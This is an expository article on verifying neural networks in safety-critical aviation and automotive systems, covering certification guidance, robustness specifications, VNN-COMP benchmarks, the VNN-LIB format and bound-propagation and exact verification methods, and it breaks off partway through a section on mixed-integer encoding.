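# Verifying AI components in safety-critical systems: methods, limits and German research

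## Why learned components need their own verification methods

A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from data. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, usually a neural network, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function reproduces a collection of examples. Manufacturers want to use such components in safety-critical systems, where a malfunction can injure or kill people. A learned component could, for example, detect pedestrians from a car or advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft.

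Verification means showing that a component meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether those requirements are the right ones. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres. Showing that its detector does this is verification. Validation includes checking whether the car can stop within 50 metres at the speeds it drives, because a detector that meets its requirement is of little use if the car cannot stop in time.

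### Verification of conventional software

Civil aviation has unusually explicit rules for conventional software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains them for DO-178B, then the main guidance for getting airborne software approved in the United States. Developers break the requirements down into more detailed ones and write code from these. For traceability, they record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it. Reviewers compare requirements, design and code with one another, and testers derive their test cases from the requirements.

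Requirements-based tests can all pass and still miss something, because many programs can meet the same requirement. To set x to twice y, a programmer can write 2 * y, y + y or y / 0.5, and may also add a branch that isn't in any requirement. Testers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests executed. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

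The weakest measure, statement coverage, demands only that every statement runs once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) demands more: the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

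Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome independently. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. If the programmer had written "A and B" by mistake, test 1 would fail. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that means at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. MC/DC can still miss errors, since the three tests above would not expose an "exclusive or" written by mistake. DO-178B nevertheless requires MC/DC for the most critical software, and its successor DO-178C still does, according to Rapita Systems' *What is MC/DC?*.

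Engineers can also examine a program without running it. Static analysis derives facts about all possible executions from the code, for example that no division by zero can occur. In a formal proof, engineers state mathematically what the program must do, and a tool checks that the code always does it. The CompCert C compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel have proofs of this kind. Engineers often have to supply intermediate facts, such as a condition that holds at the start of every pass through a loop, which requires understanding why the program works.

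### What changes when the program is a network

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. In the definition that Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives, each layer takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … and computes weighted sums

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where training has set the weights aᵢⱼ and the offsets bᵢ. It then applies a non-linear function to each sum, most commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values by zero. The results are the inputs of the next layer.

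Bollig gives two small networks of identical shape. The weights of one are simple:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the difference when x₁ is larger. The network therefore computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, and a reviewer can see why. The other network has weights that look more like the result of training:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
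h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the network returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. It may be approximating the larger of the two inputs. But nobody can name the requirement that the weight 1.13 implements, and real networks can have millions of weights.

Coverage does not help either. A program for this network consists of loops that multiply and add, plus one decision that sets negative sums to zero. A single run with the inputs 4 and 9 executes every statement and takes the decision both ways, since h₁ and h₂ receive positive sums and h₃ a negative one. The decision has only one condition, so this test achieves full MC/DC. It also passes if an error of 0.026 is acceptable. Yet for the inputs −5 and −3, whose maximum is −3, the network returns 0.07. It cannot return less, because the last layer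 multiplies non-negative numbers by positive weights, sums them and adds 0.07. The mistake is in the weights, but coverage only measures how much of the code that processes them has been executed.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described the same break in traceability at a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It said that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

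In practice, the training data partly replace written requirements. Each example fixes the desired output for one input, so the data set acts as a partial, implicit specification. It does not define the output for inputs between the examples. If the developers collected no pictures of pedestrians at night, no document records the gap. If an example is labelled wrongly, the specification is wrong for that input. An explicit specification would be better but is often hard to write. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a network.

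Assurance must therefore also cover the data. EASA developed its earlier idea of "learning assurance" further in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Developers are asked to justify that their data are correct and representative, and that the trained model copes with data not used to train it. The data should represent the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers design the system. For a camera that guides aircraft to a runway, these might include visibility, the position of the sun and the distance to the runway, each with a permitted range. The range for one parameter may depend on the value of another. Developers use the ODD to decide which data to collect, and later to recognise when the system is operating outside it.

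Verification methods for learned components are still immature. EASA stated in 2024 that it would initially accept supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) only in components below the highest assurance levels, because there were not yet ways to meet some of the most demanding objectives. A proposed third issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026), would extend it to further AI techniques and to advanced automation, where a human may not be present.

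### The basic query

A test covers one input. Proof about a network aims at all inputs in a set, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in its usual form. Let f be the function that the network computes, X the input set and ψ the specification of allowed outputs. The question is whether

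for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A verifier, the program that tries to answer this, normally searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it can rule out every counterexample, it has proved the property. Searching for a counterexample is logically equivalent to checking the property directly, but it has practical advantages. A single counterexample disproves the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Developers can also examine it and perhaps learn what went wrong.

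For the second small network, X could contain all pairs of numbers between −10 and −1, and ψ could require a negative output, as a maximum function would give. A verifier could then return the pair (−5, −3) as a counterexample. If ψ instead requires an output of at least zero, no counterexample exists, and the argument about non-negative numbers and positive weights proves this for infinitely many inputs at once. For larger networks, the verifier has to find such an argument.

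A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query of the kind it accepts. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact range of outputs with a wider estimate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. If y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. A method that ignores how y₁ and y₂ depend on each other uses only the fact that each lies between −2 and 2, so it estimates that the sum lies between −4 and 4. It therefore can't prove that the sum stays below 3 and has to return "unknown", although the property is true. An "unknown" is not evidence for or against the network. An unsound verifier is worse, since its proofs may be false.

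### Determinism, nearby inputs and error rates

In discussions of certification, neural networks are often called non-deterministic. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, quotes an EASA study in which the link between requirements and implementation is described as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats networks as systems that may give different outputs for the same input, and therefore as impossible to verify by repeating a test.

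An ordinary trained network does not behave randomly once its weights are frozen. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights, but developers normally freeze the weights afterwards, and EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval. A frozen network carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Some applications deliberately draw their answers at random, but usually in a separate step after the network. The connection between the requirement and the weights, however, is statistical.

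Tests of a trained network are repeatable, but generalising from them is difficult because the network may treat a nearby input quite differently. In conventional code, a tester can read where the behaviour changes, say at an altitude of 1,000 feet, and test just above and just below that point. A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula, and the boundaries between these combinations do not correspond to any requirement.

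The best-known consequence is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to change a network's decision. A single weighted sum shows how small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs whose weights all have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. If each input moves by 0.01 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 5. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most contributions cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.05. Random testing around an image can therefore miss a harmful change of the same size. Local robustness rules out such changes around one chosen input x₀. It means that the decision stays the same for every input x within a given distance ε of x₀.

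Unlike adversarial examples, ordinary errors arise without an attacker or a deliberate search, and developers usually know only how often they occur. A detector that is right on 99% of its test images will be wrong on roughly 1% of similar images, but developers cannot tell from this figure which ones, and it may no longer apply when the weather changes. By contrast, a conventional bug, once found, has a location in the code and a condition that triggers it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), points out that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a complete, potentially large input space.

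### Perception, control, prediction and advice

How serious these difficulties are depends on what the component does. Perception is the hardest case for proof. In one of EASA's use cases, a network detects runways in images from a landing camera, and no formula separates the images that contain a runway from those that do not. Developers can prove that the network is locally robust around particular images, but they depend on tests with labelled data to check whether it finds runways.

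A controller often receives a few physical quantities, such as speeds and angles, so engineers can specify the set of possible inputs exactly. Its behavior over time is harder to verify, because each command changes the vehicle's state and therefore the next input, and the important requirements concern whole sequences. In Bollig's example, a variable may reach a critical threshold provided it soon falls below it again, so no single output can violate the requirement.

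A prediction can eventually be checked against what happened. For example, EASA's use cases include a system that predicts the climb and descent rates of aircraft for air traffic control. Its operators can compare every prediction with the flight that followed, so they accumulate statistical evidence in service, but they discover each error too late to prevent it.

When a system only gives advice, a person makes the decision and can reject a bad suggestion. That protection is limited because, as EASA warns, operators may trust a system too much or too little. Occasionally, developers can get unusually strong evidence that an advisory system is correct. Christensen and colleagues at DLR work on simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in a table. Even a reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 GB, while the flight computer they cite has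 512 MB of memory. A neural network can compress the table, which then serves as a complete specification for the network. A pedestrian detector has no such specification. The group compared its networks with the table at every grid point. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small lookup table stores the correct advice for the rest. The combined system is correct at every grid point, but the comparison gives no guarantee between the points.

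Many systems combine several of these roles and need several kinds of evidence. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable on the sea floor, without GPS and in uncertain currents. A neural network interprets its sonar images. The engineers applied proof methods to the network by itself. They also analysed the closed loop of vehicle, controller and water, because a correct network does not guarantee that the vehicle avoids obstacles. They used simulation tests to check whether their models of the vehicle were realistic. For other systems, testing also supplies the failure rates that proof cannot. During the mission, monitors track the vehicle, since the currents may be stronger than assumed.

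## Stating what a network must do

To prove anything about a network, engineers must supply an input set and a specification. How well they can do this depends mainly on what the network's inputs represent.

### A specification that engineers can write

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early prototype that uses 45 neural networks to give turn advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, which describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder. The network returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

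One property concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft. Its input set is a box, which means a range for each input:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3.4° to either side) |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the own heading | at least 3.10 radians (π is exactly opposite) |
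| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

For every input in this box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score:

y(clear) > min( y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right) )

An aviation expert can judge whether this property is right because every input is a physical quantity, and a verifier can process it because the property consists only of numerical comparisons. Katz and colleagues also proved the opposite kind of property, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Verification competitions still use these networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties, of which four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, for a total of 186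 queries.

Even these properties are narrower than they sound. At the speeds in the table, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. Proving the property can show that the advice is sensible, but not that the aircraft will miss each other. The property also doesn't cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Relative headings run from −π to π, so those close to −π are almost head-on too, but they lie outside the box. A list of properties can therefore leave gaps between the regions it covers, just as the DLR group's lookup table leaves gaps between its grid points.

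### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

For the requirement "detect every pedestrian", the inputs are pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and none of them means anything by itself, because the same value can come from a coat, a road sign or a shadow. When a pedestrian takes a step or the sun comes out, thousands of values change although the correct answer stays the same. A person pictured in an advertisement on a bus can produce almost the same values as a real person, but the network should not report a pedestrian there.

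As with the dogs in Bollig's example, a formula for all images that contain a pedestrian would already solve the detection problem. People can label individual images, but a proof needs a definition of the whole set. Engineers can, however, formalise other desirable properties, such as fairness, for example that a network does not use sensitive attributes in loan decisions. For perception, they usually choose robustness.

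### Local robustness as a substitute

Local robustness only requires that the decision stays the same near one chosen image x₀. Suppose the network computes a score fⱼ for each class j and picks the class with the highest score, and let c be the class that it picks for x₀. The property is then

for every x with maxᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε: f_c(x) > fⱼ(x) for all j ≠ c

The maximum means that every pixel value may change, but none by more than ε. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the images are small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and ε is 1/255, or one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each of an image's 3,072 values can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same. A single proof covers all the resulting images, of which there can be up to 3³⁰⁷², a number with more than 1,400 digits.

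An object detector needs a more elaborate property because it returns many boxes instead of one class. For a reduced version of the detector YOLO, the competition's property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The network can therefore satisfy the property while also reporting objects that are not there.

Local robustness is popular because specifying it requires only an image and a number ε, not a definition of a pedestrian. Without that definition, the specification leaves out much of what a pedestrian detector should do.

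Robustness does not require the original decision to be right. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained networks to be provably robust and contributed them to the competition. One of them, trained for changes of up to 2/255, classifies 84% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66%. A network of the same type trained for 8/255 withstands larger changes, but it classifies only 57% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35%.

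The proof also covers only images very close to x₀. A camera in traffic will almost never record an image that matches a test image to within one brightness step in every pixel. Even thousands of successful proofs therefore don't guarantee anything about the next image the car records.

Many harmless changes to an image alter some pixel values a lot. If a bright edge moves sideways by one pixel, some values along it may jump from 0 to 255. Raising ε, the most that any pixel value may change, does not solve this. When ε reaches half the brightness range, every image can turn into the same uniform grey, so no network can correctly classify both an image with a pedestrian and an image without one and be robust around both.

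### Rules from engineering knowledge

Engineers sometimes know facts about a network's correct output even though they can't calculate it. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that predict how long a mechanical component will last, based on 400 to 800 sensor values recorded in flight. No formula gives the true remaining life, but the company could state three kinds of property.

Robustness here means that the prediction stays stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity means that the prediction moves in a known direction when certain inputs rise or fall. If stronger vibration indicates wear, for example, raising the vibration readings should never increase the predicted life. The company checks this for shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded measurement. If-then rules require the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given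 ranges.

Monotonicity and if-then rules come from knowledge about the component, so they can expose a network that has learned something wrong, which robustness alone cannot do. However, a network that always predicts the same lifetime would pass the robustness check and a monotonicity check that allows equal values. Only an if-then rule whose range excludes that prediction could catch it.

### Describing changes in the scene

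Another approach is to describe a change in the world, such as a camera movement, and work out which images result. Such semantic specifications are closer to what engineers care about than a limit on how much each pixel may change.

The MetaRoom benchmark does this for indoor robots. Its networks assign images of 32 by 56 pixels to 20 classes of objects. The researchers have a dense three-dimensional map of each scene, so they can calculate the image that a camera would record from a slightly different position. Let xᵢ(t) be the value of pixel i after the camera has moved by t metres. For movements of up to r metres, the input set is the box in which each pixel i lies between

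min xᵢ(t) and max xᵢ(t), taken over all t from −r to r

This box contains every image that the movement can produce, along with many others, because it lets each pixel vary independently even though a single number t determines them all. If a verifier proves the property for the box, the property also holds for the real movement. But a counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

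The box grows quickly with r, and the movements in the benchmark are tiny, at about 0.00001 metres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.00001 metres in less than a millionth of a second. Engineers would need 50,000 of these boxes to cover one metre of movement along a single axis in a single scene.

The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar idea to text. Its networks classify sentences, for instance to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers generate variants of a sentence that keep its meaning, convert each one into 30 numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The network must assign every point in the box to the right class. Again, the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and variants the researchers did not generate may lie outside it.

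### Letting a generative model define the input set

Fog, dirt or a different style of handwriting are too complicated to calculate from a map. For such changes, researchers train a generative model, a network g that produces images from a few numbers. They then connect it to the network f that they want to verify and prove a property of the combination:

for every z in Z: ψ(f(g(z))) holds

The verifier now searches through values of z instead of pixels. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, g slants an image of a handwritten digit, and z controls the slant. The classifier must recognise the digit for every z within a given distance of an average slant.

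The cGAN benchmark is closer to driving. A conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) consists of a generator, which produces images that meet a stated condition, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The discriminator also estimates the distance from the image. The property requires this estimate to stay close to the requested distance whenever all five inputs are within their given ranges. With the generator, five ranges are enough to specify a set such as "all images of a vehicle 20 metres ahead", which nobody could write down in pixels.

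But the proof covers only the images that the generator g can produce. If g never produces a vehicle in heavy rain, the proof doesn't cover rain, even if the engineers believe that one of the four numbers represents the weather. If g produces unrealistic images, the verifier may reject a good network because of an image that no camera would record. The two networks in the cGAN benchmark also learn together, so they may share an error. If the generator draws the vehicle at 25 metres when asked for 20, and the discriminator reads this image as 20, the property holds although the distance is wrong.

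Developers can compare generated images with real ones, but this only tests samples. The evidence therefore combines a proof about f ∘ g with statistical evidence that the generator g represents the real world. The approach is still useful because developers can examine the generator separately and use it for several networks.

### VNN-LIB, a common format for queries

A verifier needs the query in a file. Most tools read the network from a file in the ONNX format, which is also common outside verification, and the property from a file in a format called VNN-LIB. Such a file describes a counterexample. Written in version 1.0 of the format, the ACAS Xu property from the beginning of this section looks roughly like this:

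```
(assert (>= X0 1500))     ; distance
(assert (<= X0 1800))
(assert (>= X1 -0.06))    ; direction
(assert (<= X1 0.06))
...
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))       ; "clear of conflict" scores lowest
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

X0 to X4 are the inputs and Y0 to Y4 the outputs. The actual files contain rescaled numbers because the networks expect rescaled inputs. Any input that satisfies all the lines is a counterexample.

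*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes serious weaknesses in this version. The format had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted different variants of it. It also had no defined meaning, and a query could involve only one network with one input and one output. The developers announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, on 14 December 2025.

The main addition is that a query can refer to several networks, or to several copies of one. General monotonicity needs this. It means that

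for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′: f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where both inputs can vary. The Collins Aerospace version compares all shifted inputs with one recorded measurement, whose output is a fixed number, so one copy of the network is enough. The general property needs two copies. The same is true of global robustness, which concerns all pairs of nearby inputs instead of the surroundings of one image. A query can also compare two networks that have the same structure but different weights, for instance to check that a network still behaves the same after developers have retrained it or stored its weights with fewer digits.

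Under version 1.0, researchers had to merge the copies into one large network before verification. Roy and colleagues point out that this meant verifying a different file from the one that runs in the product. The verifier also couldn't reuse results from one copy when checking the other.

Version 2.0 also supports networks with several inputs, such as an image together with data about it, and conditions on values inside a network. Users must state which type of number a query is about. This matters because many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, although the network runs with rounded ones. The grammar still offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the rules for a power grid, for example, involve sines and cosines. In a benchmark on power grids, the researchers therefore built these calculations into the network itself.

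At the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track were available in both versions of the format, and four others only in version 2.0. Verifiers handled most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 for those with unsupported features. Version 2.0 makes it easier to state relations between numbers, but to state a requirement about pedestrians, someone must still specify which numbers represent a pedestrian.

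### Do proofs about small pixel changes matter for road safety?

One objection to much of this work is that it proves the wrong property. Fog, a low sun or a parked van that hides half of a pedestrian changes pixels by far more than 1/255, so a robustness proof at that radius doesn't cover them. The paper introducing the distribution-shift benchmark gives a similar reason for creating it, namely that most work on perception concerned artificial changes and paid less attention to real-world shifts.

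Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara tested one of the networks from the competition's traffic-sign benchmark on signs from several countries. It recognised 96% of the German signs but only 82% of the Chinese ones, even though they had removed the types of sign that the German collection lacks. The verification queries for this network cover only changes of between 1 and 15 brightness steps to three German images, so proving all of them would not reveal the lower accuracy on Chinese signs.

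These proofs guarantee that slight sensor noise or a deliberate change within ε cannot alter the decision on the images they cover. Random testing can easily miss a small change that does alter it. The guarantee doesn't extend to an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

The reply is much more convincing for controllers with few inputs, because engineers can choose the entire operating range as the input set instead of relying on sample images. The competition's cersyve benchmark, for example, contains control tasks with two to six state variables, and its properties must hold for every state within fixed bounds. Such a proof can show that a controller meets a real safety requirement, as long as the model of the vehicle is accurate. For a pedestrian detector, a robustness proof can only support the claim that slight noise won't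 make it miss a pedestrian it would otherwise detect.

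## How a property of a neural network is proved

A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how verifiers work:

s(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

The property to prove is that s(x) never exceeds 0.6. It holds because the output is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. A person can check these three cases, but a network with thousands of ReLUs has far too many cases to list. Verifiers therefore usually start with a relaxation, which replaces the ReLUs with simpler bounds that contain them. If the output of the relaxation never exceeds 0.6, the property also holds for the network.

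Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), so that s = p − q. Weighted sums are easy to bound, so the methods differ mainly in how they treat a ReLU. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is active and returns z unchanged. If u is at most 0, it is inactive and returns 0. If l is negative and u is positive, it is undecided. A verifier has to approximate only undecided ReLUs. Both ReLUs in the example are undecided, since the input of p lies between −1 and 1 and the input of q between −1.5 and 0.5.

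### Interval bounds

The simplest method calculates a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. Its rule for a ReLU is

max(0, l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ max(0, u)

So p lies between 0 and 1, and q lies between 0 and 0.5. The difference is largest when p is as large and q as small as possible:

s ≤ 1 − 0 = 1

This is above 0.6, so the method returns "unknown". The bound is too high because it combines p = 1, which requires x = 1, with q = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's example with y₁ + y₂ loses precision in the same way.

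Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so the method is practical even for very large networks. But the errors add up from layer to layer, and in a deep network not trained for this method, the bounds are often too wide to prove anything.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope method remembers how values depend on each other. It writes every value in the network as a formula in the same few unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For an undecided ReLU, it adds a new unknown e:

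ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2

This describes a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. The strip contains the graph of the ReLU, so for every z some value of e makes the formula exact. For p, λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25. For q, λ is 0.25 and μ is 0.1875. This gives

p = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁
q = 0.25(x − 0.5) + 0.1875 + 0.1875e₂ = 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e₂
s = p − q = 0.25x + 0.1875 + 0.25e₁ − 0.1875e₂

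The right side is largest for x = 1, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1:

s ≤ 0.25 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.875

The bound is better than 1 because part of x cancels when the method subtracts q from p, but it still does not prove the property.

Together, such formulas describe a zonotope, a shape with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre. Calculating with simple shapes that enclose all possible values is an application of abstract interpretation, a theory that also underlies static analysis of conventional programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) lists two tools that work with zonotopes: PyRAT from the French research institute CEA List and CORA from the Technical University of Munich. Zonotopes require more computation than intervals because every undecided ReLU adds an unknown, and all later values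 may depend on it. After 1,000 undecided ReLUs, a single value can need a formula with more than 1,000 terms.

### Linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

The strip of a zonotope has parallel edges, but the best lines above and below a ReLU need not be parallel. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, uses a separate line for each side:

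αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. Because s = p − q, an upper bound on s needs the upper line for p and the lower line for q:

p ≤ (x + 1)/2 = 0.5x + 0.5
q ≥ α(x − 0.5)
s ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

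The last expression is linear in x, so its maximum lies at one end of the range from −1 to 1. It equals |0.5 − α| + 0.5 + 0.5α, which depends strongly on the slope:

| α | Upper bound on s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For q, u is 0.5 and |l| is 1.5, so α = 0 and the bound is 1, no better than with intervals. The earlier method Fast-Lin gives both lines the slope u/(u − l), which is 0.25 for q. Its two lines are the edges of the zonotope strip, so its bound is also 0.875. On larger networks, the area rule usually works better. In the 2018 experiments, it let CROWN prove robustness to input changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could. DeepPoly, a closely related method, also uses a simple rule to set each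 slope to 0 or 1.

In a deeper network, the verifier first replaces the ReLUs of the last hidden layer with their lines, which gives a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before. It repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. At each step, the sign of a ReLU's weight in the current expression determines whether the verifier uses the upper or the lower line. The lines of each undecided ReLU depend on its l and u, so the verifier has to carry out the same calculation for each layer in turn to obtain these values.

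For m layers with n units each, the amount of computation grows in proportion to m²n³, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples it and doubling their width increases it about eightfold. Zhang and colleagues needed roughly a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units. The approach also works for smooth functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh, for which the bounding lines are tangents or connect two points on the curve.

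### Optimising the slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best slope. α-CROWN, which goes back to *Fast and Complete* (2020), does this with gradient descent. Networks are trained with the same technique, but here it changes the slopes and leaves the weights fixed.

In the example, the bound falls by 0.5 for each unit that α rises, as long as α is below 0.5. If the verifier starts at α = 0 and raises α by half this rate, or 0.25, in each step, the bound falls from 1 to 0.875 at α = 0.25 and to 0.75 at α = 0.5. Beyond 0.5, the bound rises again. If a step goes too far, the verifier can keep the best bound so far.

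*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the full procedure for a network with many layers. The verifier calculates interval bounds for every layer, chooses starting slopes, computes the linear bound, and then adjusts all slopes at once. If an adjustment moves a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, the verifier resets it to the nearest end of that range. T adjustments require T additional passes through the network.

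No slope brings the bound below 0.75. At x = 0.5, the upper line allows p to be 0.75, although its true value is 0.5, while q can be 0. Every method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape has to allow this combination, because the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU's graph is the smallest such shape for the given l and u. To prove the property, the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

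### Reluplex

Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. Bollig writes each ReLU as a formula with two linear cases and concludes that an algorithm can in principle settle every such query. With n ReLUs, trying all combinations means solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems, so practical methods try to avoid most of them.

Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex searches for a counterexample to the property. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and corrects these violations one at a time.

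For the example, it is enough to show that s cannot be 0.6 or more. A simplified search goes like this:

1. Start with x = 0, p = 0 and q = 0. Then s = 0, which is too small.
2. Raise p to 0.6, so that s = 0.6. Now p no longer equals ReLU(x).
3. Raise x to 0.6 to repair this. Now q should be 0.1.
4. Set q to 0.1. Then s drops to 0.5 and is too small again.

Each further round raises x by 0.1 without getting closer to the goal. Reluplex counts the repairs for each ReLU and splits when there are too many, which meant five in the experiments. It assumes this ReLU is active in one branch and inactive in the other, and continues the search in both.

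Tighter bounds often make a split unnecessary. If s is at least 0.6, then p = s + q is also at least 0.6, because q is not negative. So p is active, and x equals p and is at least 0.6. The input of q is then at least 0.1, so q is active too and equals x − 0.5. But then s = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which contradicts the assumption. So there is no counterexample, and the property is proved without a split. The relaxations above use only the assumed inputs to bound the output, whereas this argument also uses the output condition to narrow down x.

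In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often decided all the others. When Reluplex finds a contradiction, it checks which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

The running times varied widely. One property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found counterexamples in 35 networks to a related property, that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score in such a situation. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the property, which was too strict, rather than in the networks.

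### Mixed-integer encoding

Engineers can also translate the query into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a general-purpose solver. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the encoding. For an undecided ReLU with input z and output y, it uses an auxiliary variable t and a binary variable δ:

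z = y − t, y ≥ 0, t ≥ 0
y ≤ u(1 − δ)
t ≤ −lδ
δ is 0 or 1

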